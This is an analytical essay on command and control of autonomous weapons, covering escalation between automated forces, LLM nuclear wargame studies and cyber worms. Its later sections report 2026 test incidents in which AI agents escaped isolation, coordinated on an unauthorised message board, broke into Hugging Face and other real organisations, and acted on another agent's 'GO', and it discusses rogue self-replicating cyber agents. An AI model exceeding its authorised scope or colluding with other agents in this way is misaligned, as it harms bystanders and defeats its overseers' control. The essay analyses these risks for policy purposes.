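Armies have long had to operate when commanders cannot reach their troops. Many Western forces use mission command, an approach with roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army. The commander explains the operation's purpose and intended result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025) lists the seven principles in the US Army's version: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission-type orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Disciplined initiative means acting without asking, but within the commander's intent.

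Suppose a lieutenant has orders to destroy a bridge by 18:00 so that enemy tanks cannot reach a town. When she arrives, the tanks have already crossed, and friendly troops need the bridge to escape. She leaves it standing because the reason for the order no longer applies, but software with the instruction "destroy the bridge by 18:00" would blow it up.

The lieutenant also infers things the order leaves out. She would wait for a bus to get off the bridge, and she has some idea of how many soldiers the bridge is worth. She may also notice that her orders are out of date. If nobody has fired for an hour and enemy soldiers are standing around in the open, she will suspect that something has changed, whereas a drone could treat them as easier targets.

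People learn much of this by working together. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025) observes that the best staffs learn their commander's style and needs over time, and that soldiers in the best small units can recognise one another in the dark by silhouette and gait.

But people who are cut off can fail badly too. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant on the Philippine island of Lubang, kept fighting for 29 years after Japan surrendered in 1945. He thought leaflets announcing the surrender were enemy tricks, and stopped only when his former commander came to relieve him in person. He kept fighting because he was trying both to follow his commander's intent and to guard against deception. A weapon whose software rejects every message it cannot verify could make the same mistake, though for less time because it would run out of fuel.

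General-purpose AI agents can now interpret ordinary language, so they may infer far more from an order than a program that matches radar signals, but it is hard to know when they will get it wrong. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, a September 2026 War on the Rocks essay, cites results from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who sees a soldier do something very hard can usually trust them with something easy, but that inference is much less safe with software.

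### "Meaningful human command"

Diplomats and campaigners have long debated "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes this to mean that an operator directly oversees the machine and can intervene. The paper objects that such control requires a continuous link, which the enemy can attack, and loses the speed that makes autonomy useful. It proposes replacing it with "meaningful human command", in which a commander sets the machine's purpose, limits and acceptable level of risk, and the machine decides how to carry out the mission, while people remain responsible for the result.

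The paper illustrates this with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it relaxes the limit and takes the detour. The commander approves when he later hears of it.

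That is probably the right decision for an ambulance, but it would be alarming in a weapon. For example, a strike drone that may attack only inside a marked area might find a tank just beyond the edge. If its request for permission failed, it might infer that the commander would want the tank destroyed, and fire. If the tank was friendly, approval afterwards could not undo the strike. Hepworth and colleagues also say that machines should act within certified bounds, which is hard to reconcile with a vehicle that relaxes its own bounds. A military could resolve this by letting software adjust a weapon's route and speed but never where, when or what it may attack.

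There is little evidence that machines can follow a commander's intent. In 2020 Robert Bunker assessed how well the main principles of mission command apply to machines. He answered "no" for mutual trust and "yes and no" for understanding, intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues keep the "no" but change the other four to "yes", citing advances in AI, earlier research and a fictional story in which they decided that the vehicle would work. They also acknowledge that researchers have not measured or even defined machine understanding.

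They propose that commanders develop "functional confidence" in a machine within set bounds, in place of mutual trust. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues against judging a model by its reliability alone, and would look at how well people and machines adapt together under uncertainty. Experience can also mislead. Michael cites a survey in which the soldiers who direct air strikes thought drones riskier than crewed aircraft, but those who had worked with drones were more likely to prefer them. Soldiers who work with a drone whose pilot is on the radio learn little about how a drone will behave when it has lost contact.

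The War on the Rocks essay addresses responsibility more directly. Its author, who commands dozens of AI agents as a hobby, admits that software, unlike a person, does not become answerable when ordered into a position, so commanders must take responsibility for every risk. He recommends building trust in agents by watching how they perform when cut off from their commander. His own agents hunt for underpriced computer hardware, where a mistake costs money, so their record is weak evidence of how weapons would perform.

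Still, the proposal addresses a real weakness in demands for constant control. Some weapons will lose contact whatever the policy, so commanders need a way to set their instructions in advance. An earlier version by Kate Devitt may suit weapons better. She based it on the directives in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they could no longer speak, and would have commanders specify permitted actions for different scenarios. Her method covers only foreseen scenarios, but a weapon could be set to stop attacking in all others.

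### Headquarters or the front line

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, January 2026), the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recommends mission command, which combines central direction with local decisions. The paper also examines two alternatives. A general might try to direct everything from headquarters if AI can digest far more information than a human staff, or swarms of machines might make all their own decisions.

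ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarises the argument that command is limited mainly by information, not brainpower. Front-line units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't, and AI makes both more capable without removing this difference. Better computers may not clear up the picture, because the enemy can use AI to coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements.

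This is a good argument against running a war from one computer, but it doesn't show that the local decision-maker should be a machine. The drone east of the river can see the tanks and headquarters can't, but only headquarters knows about the ceasefire. Losing the link makes local decisions more necessary and less well informed. The analysis also assumes that AI removes human brainpower as a bottleneck, which is optimistic because AI still makes mistakes that people would not. If AI falls short of that, the case for mission command still holds for human units but is weaker for weapons.

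Decentralised decisions can be dangerous even when people make them. RAND researchers warned that adopting mission command could lead China's armed forces to behave more aggressively and with less coordination in a crisis. A local commander who takes a sensible risk to win a skirmish may not know that diplomats are close to a deal.

### Planning to fight without a link

In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, an August 2026 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Daniels says US forces should presume that connectivity will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations. He expects AI to help, for example by letting autonomous systems keep tracking targets after losing contact with their operators. But he thinks the technology has advanced faster than the testing, training and rules on authority that troops need to trust it. He recommends settling who has authority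 over an AI system at each stage of its life, getting feedback from troops to developers faster, testing systems under conditions they were not trained on, and teaching troops to use AI with "earned confidence".

These are sensible recommendations, and the one on testing is most relevant to weapons that lose contact. It is less clear that militaries should plan to be without a link most of the time. Preparing for the worst is prudent, but planners who treat lost contact as normal may build weapons that need no link and then see little reason to pay for better communications. Jamming is often local or temporary, and even a few seconds of contact every ten minutes would be enough to pass on news of a ceasefire.

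Daniels also draws lessons from how John Deere and Tesla earned users' trust in autonomous machines. But tractors don't face an enemy trying to deceive them, and a company can collect data from its vehicles every day. A drone that explodes while out of contact sends back very little data, so its developers may never learn that it hit the wrong vehicle. Tesla is also an awkward model for trust, since US safety regulators found in 2024 that its Autopilot software did too little to keep drivers paying attention.

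The study's supporters include Leidos, a large defence contractor, and Primer AI, which sells AI software to militaries. The Atlantic Council says donors do not control its work, and the study's recommendations on testing and authority would probably slow some sales. The supporters' commercial interest is more of a concern for the premise that communication links will usually fail, because that premise increases demand for autonomous systems.

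## When opposing autonomous forces react to each other

An enemy can deliberately jam or deceive an autonomous weapon. If both armies use autonomous weapons, the weapons can also trigger each other by accident, because each side's weapons react to what the other side's do.

A harmless case from 2011 shows how this can happen. Two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for the same biology book. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, to undercut it slightly. The other set its price at 1.270589 times its rival's, perhaps because that seller didn't own a copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. Either rule is sensible if the other price stays fixed. Together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 in every round, which would take a $100 book past $14 million after 50 rounds. The biologist Michael Eisen saw the actual price rise above $23 million.

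Both sellers could have tested their programs thoroughly and found nothing wrong, because the fault appeared only when the programs interacted. Militaries are in a worse position because rivals keep their software secret so that nobody can exploit it. A military can only test its weapons against its best guess at the enemy's software, and either side may change its software before the weapons meet.

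*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the term "flash war" for a spiral of automated attacks and counter-attacks that starts with an error and moves too quickly for people to intervene. The term comes from the "flash crash" in the US stock market on 6 May 2010.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The main US share indices had already fallen more than 4% that day. They then fell another 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to the official report by two regulators, the SEC and the CFTC.

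At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company had started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set its program to target sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. That seems cautious, because heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers.

But high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while buying only about 200 more than they sold. Trading volume was high, but there were few real buyers. For every 10,000 contracts that changed hands, the fund's program was set to sell 900 more.

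At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. IFM (2011) explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave buyers time to return. E-mini prices stabilised when trading resumed, but many individual shares, which trade elsewhere, kept falling for several more minutes.

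People still disagree about the cause. The regulators' account starts with the fund's large sale. In a survey a month later, more than 80% of US retail financial advisers mainly blamed overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded much as they did on the three previous days. They may still have made it worse, because behaviour that is harmless on a normal day can deepen a fall when someone is selling very heavily.

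The official report also found no market manipulation, according to a *New York Times* account quoted by Mother Jones (2010). Yet in 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but it is unclear how much they affected the crash.

The investigators had records that identified every account and timed every trade to the second. After a clash between drones, each government would have only its own records and probably wouldn't want to share them.

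### Where the analogy fails

The crash is a good model of how reasonable automatic rules can trigger one another faster than people can react. It differs from a military conflict mainly in that a stock market has an authority that can halt all trading at once. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre points out that financial regulators can force competitors to accept circuit breakers, while states would have to agree on them voluntarily. Exchanges also cancelled many of the worst trades afterwards, but the damage from a missile strike can't be reversed. Finally, falling prices attract buyers who profit by ending the crash, while few people profit by intervening in a military conflict.

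Trading programs also interact every day, so their owners have many chances to learn how they affect one another, but opposing weapons may first interact in a crisis.

In some ways a flash war is less likely to get out of control than a flash crash. A trading program can make thousands of trades a minute, whereas a drone carries only a few missiles and has to be within range of its target. Two patrols that start shooting at each other will soon run out of ammunition or targets, unless the fight draws in other forces.

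### A clash between two patrols

Suppose two countries, North and South, both claim a strait, and each patrols it with 20 armed drones. Both have programmed their drones to return fire. When a missile arrives, the two nearest drones on that side each fire one back. A missile takes 20 seconds to cross the strait.

| Seconds since the false detection | What happens | Missiles fired so far |
|---|---|---|
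| 0 | A northern drone mistakes sunlight on the water for a missile launch and fires at a southern drone | 1 |
| 20 | The missile arrives, and two southern drones return fire | 3 |
| 40 | Northern drones, now really under attack, fire four missiles | 7 |
| 60 | Southern drones fire eight | 15 |
| 80 | Northern drones fire 16 | 31 |

Only the first missile came from an error. After that, every drone correctly detected an attack and followed its rule. Each side's records show that the other fired first. South's records are correct, but North's officers have no immediate reason to doubt their own, so both governments think they are defending themselves.

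Whether an exchange like this grows depends on *r*, the average number of missiles fired in response to each one. Here *r* is 2, so each volley is twice as large as the last. If *r* is below 1, the exchange ends after an average of 1/(1 − *r*) missiles. For example, if the drones return fire only when a missile hits something, and 40% of missiles hit, *r* falls to 0.8 and the exchange ends after an average of five missiles.

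A human check would help most before the first shot. One of North's operators might see a flash but no missile, and refuse to fire. South's operators would have a harder job, because a second look would confirm that the attack on them is real. They could stop the exchange only by deciding that a drone isn't worth a battle, or by asking North whether it meant to fire. Either would probably take longer than 20 seconds.

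A pause works even if nobody understands what has happened. Suppose North's drones must hold fire for ten minutes after their first volley. They fire one missile, South fires two, and the exchange ends after three missiles. If only South has this rule, North fires four more, and the exchange ends after seven. Either country can stop the escalation alone, though it may lose a few drones. But if the attack was deliberate, an enemy who knew about the pause could use those ten minutes to destroy the patrol. Commanders can accept that risk more easily for drones than for a ship with 300 people on board, so the rule could make an exception for protecting crews.

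*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines a much worse version. National leaders show toughness during negotiations by programming fleets of millions of drones to enforce stricter border rules. One violation triggers a response that crosses a deeper boundary, which triggers another response, and so on until almost everyone is dead. For that to happen, governments would have to automate nearly all their forces and be unable to switch them off. The beginning is more plausible than the end, because players in a wargame have already used automation to show toughness.

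### Wargames with people

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by RAND, describes that game. It was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had autonomous systems. Players changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation.

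Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other without anyone caring. Instead, the fighting in the game escalated until people died, and "it was a different game after that". RAND calls the study exploratory. A single game can show how escalation could happen, but not how likely it is.

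In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the US president during a simulated crisis between an American aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

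Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and how well its crew was trained, but neither had a significant effect on the experts' choices. That is worrying if it holds in real life, because a commander should restrict an inaccurate weapon more tightly. After the accident, the experts' choices depended on whether China seemed to want to escalate. Teams that had acted aggressively before the accident did so again 94% of the time, compared with 65% for teams that had tried to calm things down. All the teams advised the country that caused the accident, so the study doesn't show whether the victims would have believed it was accidental.

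### Wargames with language models

Lamparth and colleagues also gave the game to three language models from OpenAI. The models chose about half of the 21 possible actions as often as the experts did, but differed from the experts and from one another on the rest. Describing the simulated players as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) tested five language models by having eight copies of the same model each run an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. All five models showed sudden, hard-to-predict escalation, in rare cases up to nuclear attack. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

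Newer models can still escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Both players moved at the same time each turn. The simulation sometimes replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, though this partly reflects the accident probability Payne set.

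Models in the tournament could not tell a rival's accidents from deliberate moves, and models that had suffered accidents sometimes tried to gain an advantage from seeming reckless. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks happened because accidents pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the lesser nuclear action it had chosen. No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, even when it was losing.

The design of the game may explain some of this. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe a game in which AI players act out a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The players also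 described their moves freely, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson say they cannot tell what made the difference because they ran each version only a few times.

If objectives do drive escalation, that is only partly reassuring, because a military will almost always give its systems an objective. But commanders could then at least reduce the danger by wording the objective carefully.

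League and Dawson also warn that running one model a thousand times measures that model precisely but doesn't reveal its bias. In their Napoleonic wargames, the AI player running France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what was happening in the game. It seems to have been following the historical record rather than responding to the game.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency on a larger scale, using about 380,000 answers from eight models. In crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, and most of these choices were threats. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. A commander who asks a model once may therefore get advice that the model would contradict if asked again.

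In these experiments, the models play governments or their advisers, so the results are most relevant to leaders who ask AI for advice after a clash. None of the experiments tests drones that react to each other in seconds, and such drones can escalate by following a simple return-fire rule, without any reasoning.

### Why leaders might not retaliate

Sceptics can point to cases in which the loss of a drone did not start a war. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 surveillance drone. President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes beforehand because killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that national security professionals in wargames retaliated less for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft.

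Leaders may also accept that a machine made a mistake, particularly if neither side wants to fight. A RAND study for the US Air Force found that individual technologies are rarely the main cause when deterrence fails, but suggested that the risk is greatest when several together worsen old problems. *A Stable Nuclear Future* suggests that autonomous systems could even make nuclear escalation less likely by giving countries more time.

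These are good reasons to doubt that a clash between two drone patrols would lead straight to a major war. But countries may send drones to places where they wouldn't risk a crew, so there could be more clashes even if each is less dangerous. The restraint also depends on nobody dying, and one of the 31 missiles over the strait could hit a fishing boat. Leaders may also not believe that an attack was a mistake, as when Iran's government called the Vincennes's attack on its airliner deliberate. If a country blames its software for an intentional attack, later honest explanations will be harder to believe.

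### Hotlines, signals and distance

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline would help after the clash in the strait, but the drones fired 31 missiles in 80 seconds, probably before anyone could have picked up a phone. It therefore works best with an automatic pause long enough for people to use it. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought the five-second trading halt had worked well in 2010 but could be too short after a major news event. Two governments would need far longer to compare what their sensors had recorded, and one of them may not answer, as when China declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

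Rivals can also agree beforehand on how their forces should behave near each other. In Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre suggests the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea as a model. It required ships to stay out of each other's way, banned simulated attacks such as aiming guns at the other side's ships, and provided for agreed signals.

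A version for drones could forbid them to point targeting radars at each other and require them to turn away after an unclear detection. Each side could see whether the other's drones obeyed without inspecting their software. A signal that a drone may fire without human approval would be harder to trust, because outsiders could not check it and a country might fake it to look tough.

Scharre also recommended that Russia and China publicly promise to keep people in charge of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, which neither had done when he gave the interview. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including both of them, have now made some form of this commitment. The commitment is easy to make and doesn't cover conventional weapons, so the drones in the strait could still fire.

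Keeping the two patrols apart would help more. If the drones' missiles can fly 20 kilometres and the patrols stay 50 kilometres from each other, a drone that seems to detect an attack can treat the detection as a probable error, because the other patrol is out of range. Exclusion zones like this are easiest to agree on where neither side needs to be. In a strait that both countries claim, each may see withdrawing its drones as giving up the claim.

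## Loss of control over autonomous cyber weapons

Drone patrols that start shooting at each other will eventually run out of missiles, but a cyber weapon can reuse the same code against every vulnerable computer it can reach through a network. If it also copies itself, the number of weapons grows while its operators are still working out what went wrong.

A worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, may pass through several neutral countries before it reaches an enemy network. Unlike a missile, which usually leaves nothing behind when it crosses neutral airspace, a worm can leave a working copy of itself on every computer it infects along the way, and the victims can then study and reuse the code. WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that spread worldwide in 2017, both used an attack method that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and failed to keep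 secret.

Recalling a worm is also harder than recalling an aircraft, because the order has to reach every copy, including those on computers that are switched off. If a stop order reached 99.9% of 75,000 copies, 75 would remain. Any one of them could start spreading again unless people had patched the flaw the worm exploits.

### Slammer and the time available to people

On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. It infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides by Paxson and Moore, gives that rate for roughly the first 40 seconds.

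The earlier formula for a faulty weapon's damage potential assumed a fixed number of weapons. For a worm, that number grows:

*Infected computers* are at most the smaller of:
- the number of vulnerable computers the worm can reach
- the starting number × 2^(time ÷ doubling time)

The ship's crew in the earlier example needed 32 seconds to respond to an alert. At Slammer's early rate, one infected computer becomes about 14 in that time and about 1,000 in 85 seconds. Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes and would take six hours to grow that much, which is long enough to wake people up and discuss a response.

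Many networks began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which is quick by human standards. But Moore and colleagues found that even the earliest blocking started long after the worm had infected almost every vulnerable computer. The blocking reduced congestion but did not limit the spread.

Exponential growth also changes how much a faster response helps. Halving the time needed to stop a faulty drone can at best halve its wrong attacks, while doing the same for a worm that is still growing freely cuts 1,000 infected computers to about 32. A faster response prevents no infections if it still comes after the worm has run out of computers to infect, so responding to Slammer in 30 minutes instead of an hour would have made no difference.

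The 8.5-second doubling time is approximate. Moore and colleagues estimated that each copy initially infected about seven computers a minute, which implies a doubling time closer to six seconds under continuous exponential growth. Growth slowed after about three minutes because the worm had used up much of the available network capacity. Neither the uncertainty in the doubling time nor the later slowdown changes the conclusion about human response.

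Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) also reports that data-entry terminals for emergency calls failed in Bellevue, Washington. The worm was unusually easy to block because few essential services used the same network port. Blocking a worm that spread through ordinary web traffic might have done more harm than the worm itself.

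### What the makers intended and what happened

The table compares Slammer with three other well-known worms. The figures for spread and damage are mostly rough estimates.

| Worm | Intended scope | Built-in limits | Actual spread | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | Computers across the internet | Looked for an existing copy, but sometimes installed another anyway | Perhaps 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet | Slow or crashed computers, costing between $100,000 and $10 million |
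| Slammer (2003) | Unknown, but it chose addresses at random | None known | At least 75,000 computers | Network outages and the failures they caused |
| Stuxnet (found in 2010) | Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz | Equipment checks, a copy limit and a date to stop spreading | About 100,000 computers, some 60% of them in Iran | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges, and little lasting harm elsewhere |
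| NotPetya (2017) | Organisations in Ukraine | No effective check on a victim's country or owner | At least 65 countries | More than $10 billion, according to the White House |

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wanted to show how weak computer security was, according to the appeals court that upheld his conviction. His worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Administrators could have kept the worm out by making their computers always report that they had one, so Morris programmed it to install another copy one time in seven even when a computer reported this. He underestimated how often copies of the worm would check the same computer. A computer checked 70 times would end up with about ten extra copies, which could be enough to crash it.

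Morris and a friend then sent out instructions for stopping the worm, but it had clogged the network, so the instructions arrived too late. Morris had lost both forms of control that a commander relies on, since he had wrongly predicted how the worm would behave and could not correct the mistake in time.

Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, was meant to damage centrifuges. Its makers limited the damage far more carefully than the spread. It attacked only if it found particular industrial controllers connected to at least 33 devices that set motor speeds, from either of two manufacturers, and if those devices had run at certain speeds for about 13 days. On other computers it did little except try to spread.

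American officials told the *New York Times* in 2012 that a coding error had let Stuxnet escape from Natanz. But the security company Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to five organisations in Iran, which suggests that much of the spread began where the makers first released the worm. They needed it to spread to reach a plant with no internet connection, so even if the error was real, they must have expected the worm to reach other computers and tolerated much of that spread.

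NotPetya's makers seem to have tolerated even more collateral damage. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for the attack, which first spread through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. The worm wiped computers at companies with offices in Ukraine, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk, and also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

The attackers presumably did not want to hit Rosneft, but they could tell whose computers they had entered. The security company ESET found that the compromised accounting program gave them each victim's company registration number. There is no sign that they used this information to spare anyone. Whoever releases a destructive worm without such a check accepts that it will hit bystanders.

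The right remedy depends on whether the damage came from a mistake or from a decision to build the weapon without limits. Better engineering could have prevented the extra copies of Morris's worm, but it cannot stop a government that is willing to damage other countries' computers from leaving the limits out.

### Dangers from software that makes plans

None of these worms could make a new plan when something unexpected happened. In 2012 the Estonian computer scientist Enn Tyugu considered what would change once cyber weapons could choose their own intermediate goals, and described four main ways in which commanders might lose control of them:

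- *Misreading the situation.* The weapon operates on networks its designers may never have seen, so it can make a sensible plan for circumstances that don't exist. Tyugu thought this was hard to avoid and suggested confining weapons to familiar kinds of computer.
- *Misinterpreting a command.* He expected this to be the most common problem but the easiest to prevent, by keeping the language of commands as simple as possible.
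- *Losing contact.* The weapon keeps acting on old orders. One option is for it to destroy itself if it receives no messages for some time.
- *Forming unwanted coalitions.* Weapons that negotiate with one another may start cooperating in ways their commanders did not intend and can only partly observe.

Tyugu thought it practically impossible to prove mathematically that such weapons were safe for their users. He recommended strict constraints and careful testing, but warned that nobody could fully verify that the software would keep to the constraints. *Situation awareness and control errors of cyber weapons* (Tyugu, 2013) returned to misread situations and misunderstood commands, and examined known cases of misbehaviour.

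In his most dramatic scenario, set in 2045, agents from several countries start a cyber conflict on their own. He offered it as a warning rather than a forecast. The scenario depends on software having its own desires, but agents that are only trying to finish the tasks people gave them can also form a coalition.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In July and August 2026, three organisations reported that AI agents had targeted real people or companies during cybersecurity tests. Nobody had sent the agents against these targets. Although the agents were not weapons, the incidents are useful evidence about what can happen when people delegate a cyber operation to software that plans.

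OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers break-ins the company found when it reviewed its own tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on agents from both companies. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the permissive conditions of AISI's tests.

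| Tester | What the tester authorised | What went beyond it | How often | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Solving hacking exercises, with agents isolated from the internet and from one another | Agents communicated, reached the internet, and entered parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems | About 700 agents joined the attack | Eight days from the first break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's alert |
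| Anthropic | Finding hidden data on a fictional network | Agents entered the systems of three real organisations | 6 of 141,006 runs | About three months for the earliest cases |
| AISI | Solving a cyber challenge, with internet access allowed and misuse filters off | Agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations | 10 of 122 runs | Activity ran from 25 to 28 July, and AISI contained it about an hour after discovery |

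The figure of 700 comes from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

AISI's rate of 8% is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the two are not comparable. Anthropic counted every run in which its models could have obtained internet access, across many kinds of test, while AISI deliberately gave agents access. AISI's 19 actions came from "a few connected behaviors", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), so they were not independent failures. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and caused no known harm. Neither rate is a sensible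 estimate for a military agent with different instructions and tools.

The delays in discovery are more informative. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The people who responded to a system outage in early July did not know what these findings meant. They rebuilt the affected system, which wiped the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July, agents had set up a new board and regained internet access.

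Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the break-in the next day. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review, and the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. A commander in the same position might learn from the victim that a weapon had exceeded its orders, or might not find out at all.

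Three of Tyugu's dangers appear in these reports. In Anthropic's tests, its AI model Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, so Claude treated real companies as part of the exercise. In one case, an OpenAI agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board, as if that agent had the authority to approve it. The agents on the board also resembled an unwanted coalition, sharing out work and offering one another help.

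Pressure to finish the task also mattered. OpenAI says that before the incident its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the exercises discussed on the board. The agents had no good way to give up. A military agent that cannot reach its assigned target might likewise look for a way in through systems it is not authorised to enter.

Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. In Anthropic's tests, an older model continued its attack in all four runs after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic's newest model stopped when it reached that conclusion, though it had already scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one company's application. This could mean that newer models are more careful, but Anthropic rightly warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

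Both companies say that the safeguards on their public products would have greatly reduced or blocked the behaviour. OpenAI found that its production setup could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But many of those safeguards exist to stop AI from attacking computers, so a military would have to remove or replace them in a cyber weapon. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But its researchers had improved the monitoring using lessons from that incident, so the result doesn't show how well it would detect something new.

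### Could a military cyber agent cause a catastrophe?

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that a rogue cyber weapon could cause a catastrophe well before anyone builds a superintelligent AI. Their argument has three main steps:

1. AI tools can already carry out nearly every stage of a cyber attack, so what remains is mostly to combine them and make their planning reliable.
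2. Governments have reasons to aim such weapons at power, fuel and water systems, and to field them before testing is complete. A small state might even want one that retaliates automatically if an attack cuts off its leaders.
3. A weapon that spreads copies of itself around the world, and replaces the ones defenders remove, could survive almost any attempt to get rid of it.

The 2026 incidents support the first step, independent planning. Dubber and Lazar considered it the weakest step in 2025, but OpenAI's agents have since combined many actions over several days. The incidents provide little evidence for the third step. Anthropic reports that none of its models copied itself out of the test environment, and the agents in OpenAI's account ran on the company's own infrastructure, where it could stop them.

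A planning agent is much larger than an ordinary worm and needs far more computing power. The Slammer worm fitted into a single 404-byte message. If an agent needed a 500-gigabyte AI model, transferring one copy over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take about 11 hours, and the copy would then need powerful processors to run on.

Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without being detected in time. They add that a weapon could put the full model on a few neglected but powerful machines and only small programs elsewhere. This is a good answer to the claim that defenders would notice the traffic, but it is less convincing on whether a weapon could find enough powerful machines, because powerful processors are expensive and their owners often notice when someone else is using them. A weapon could avoid this problem by relying on a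 model on its own owner's servers, but then that owner could switch it off. The need for powerful machines will also matter less as smaller models improve.

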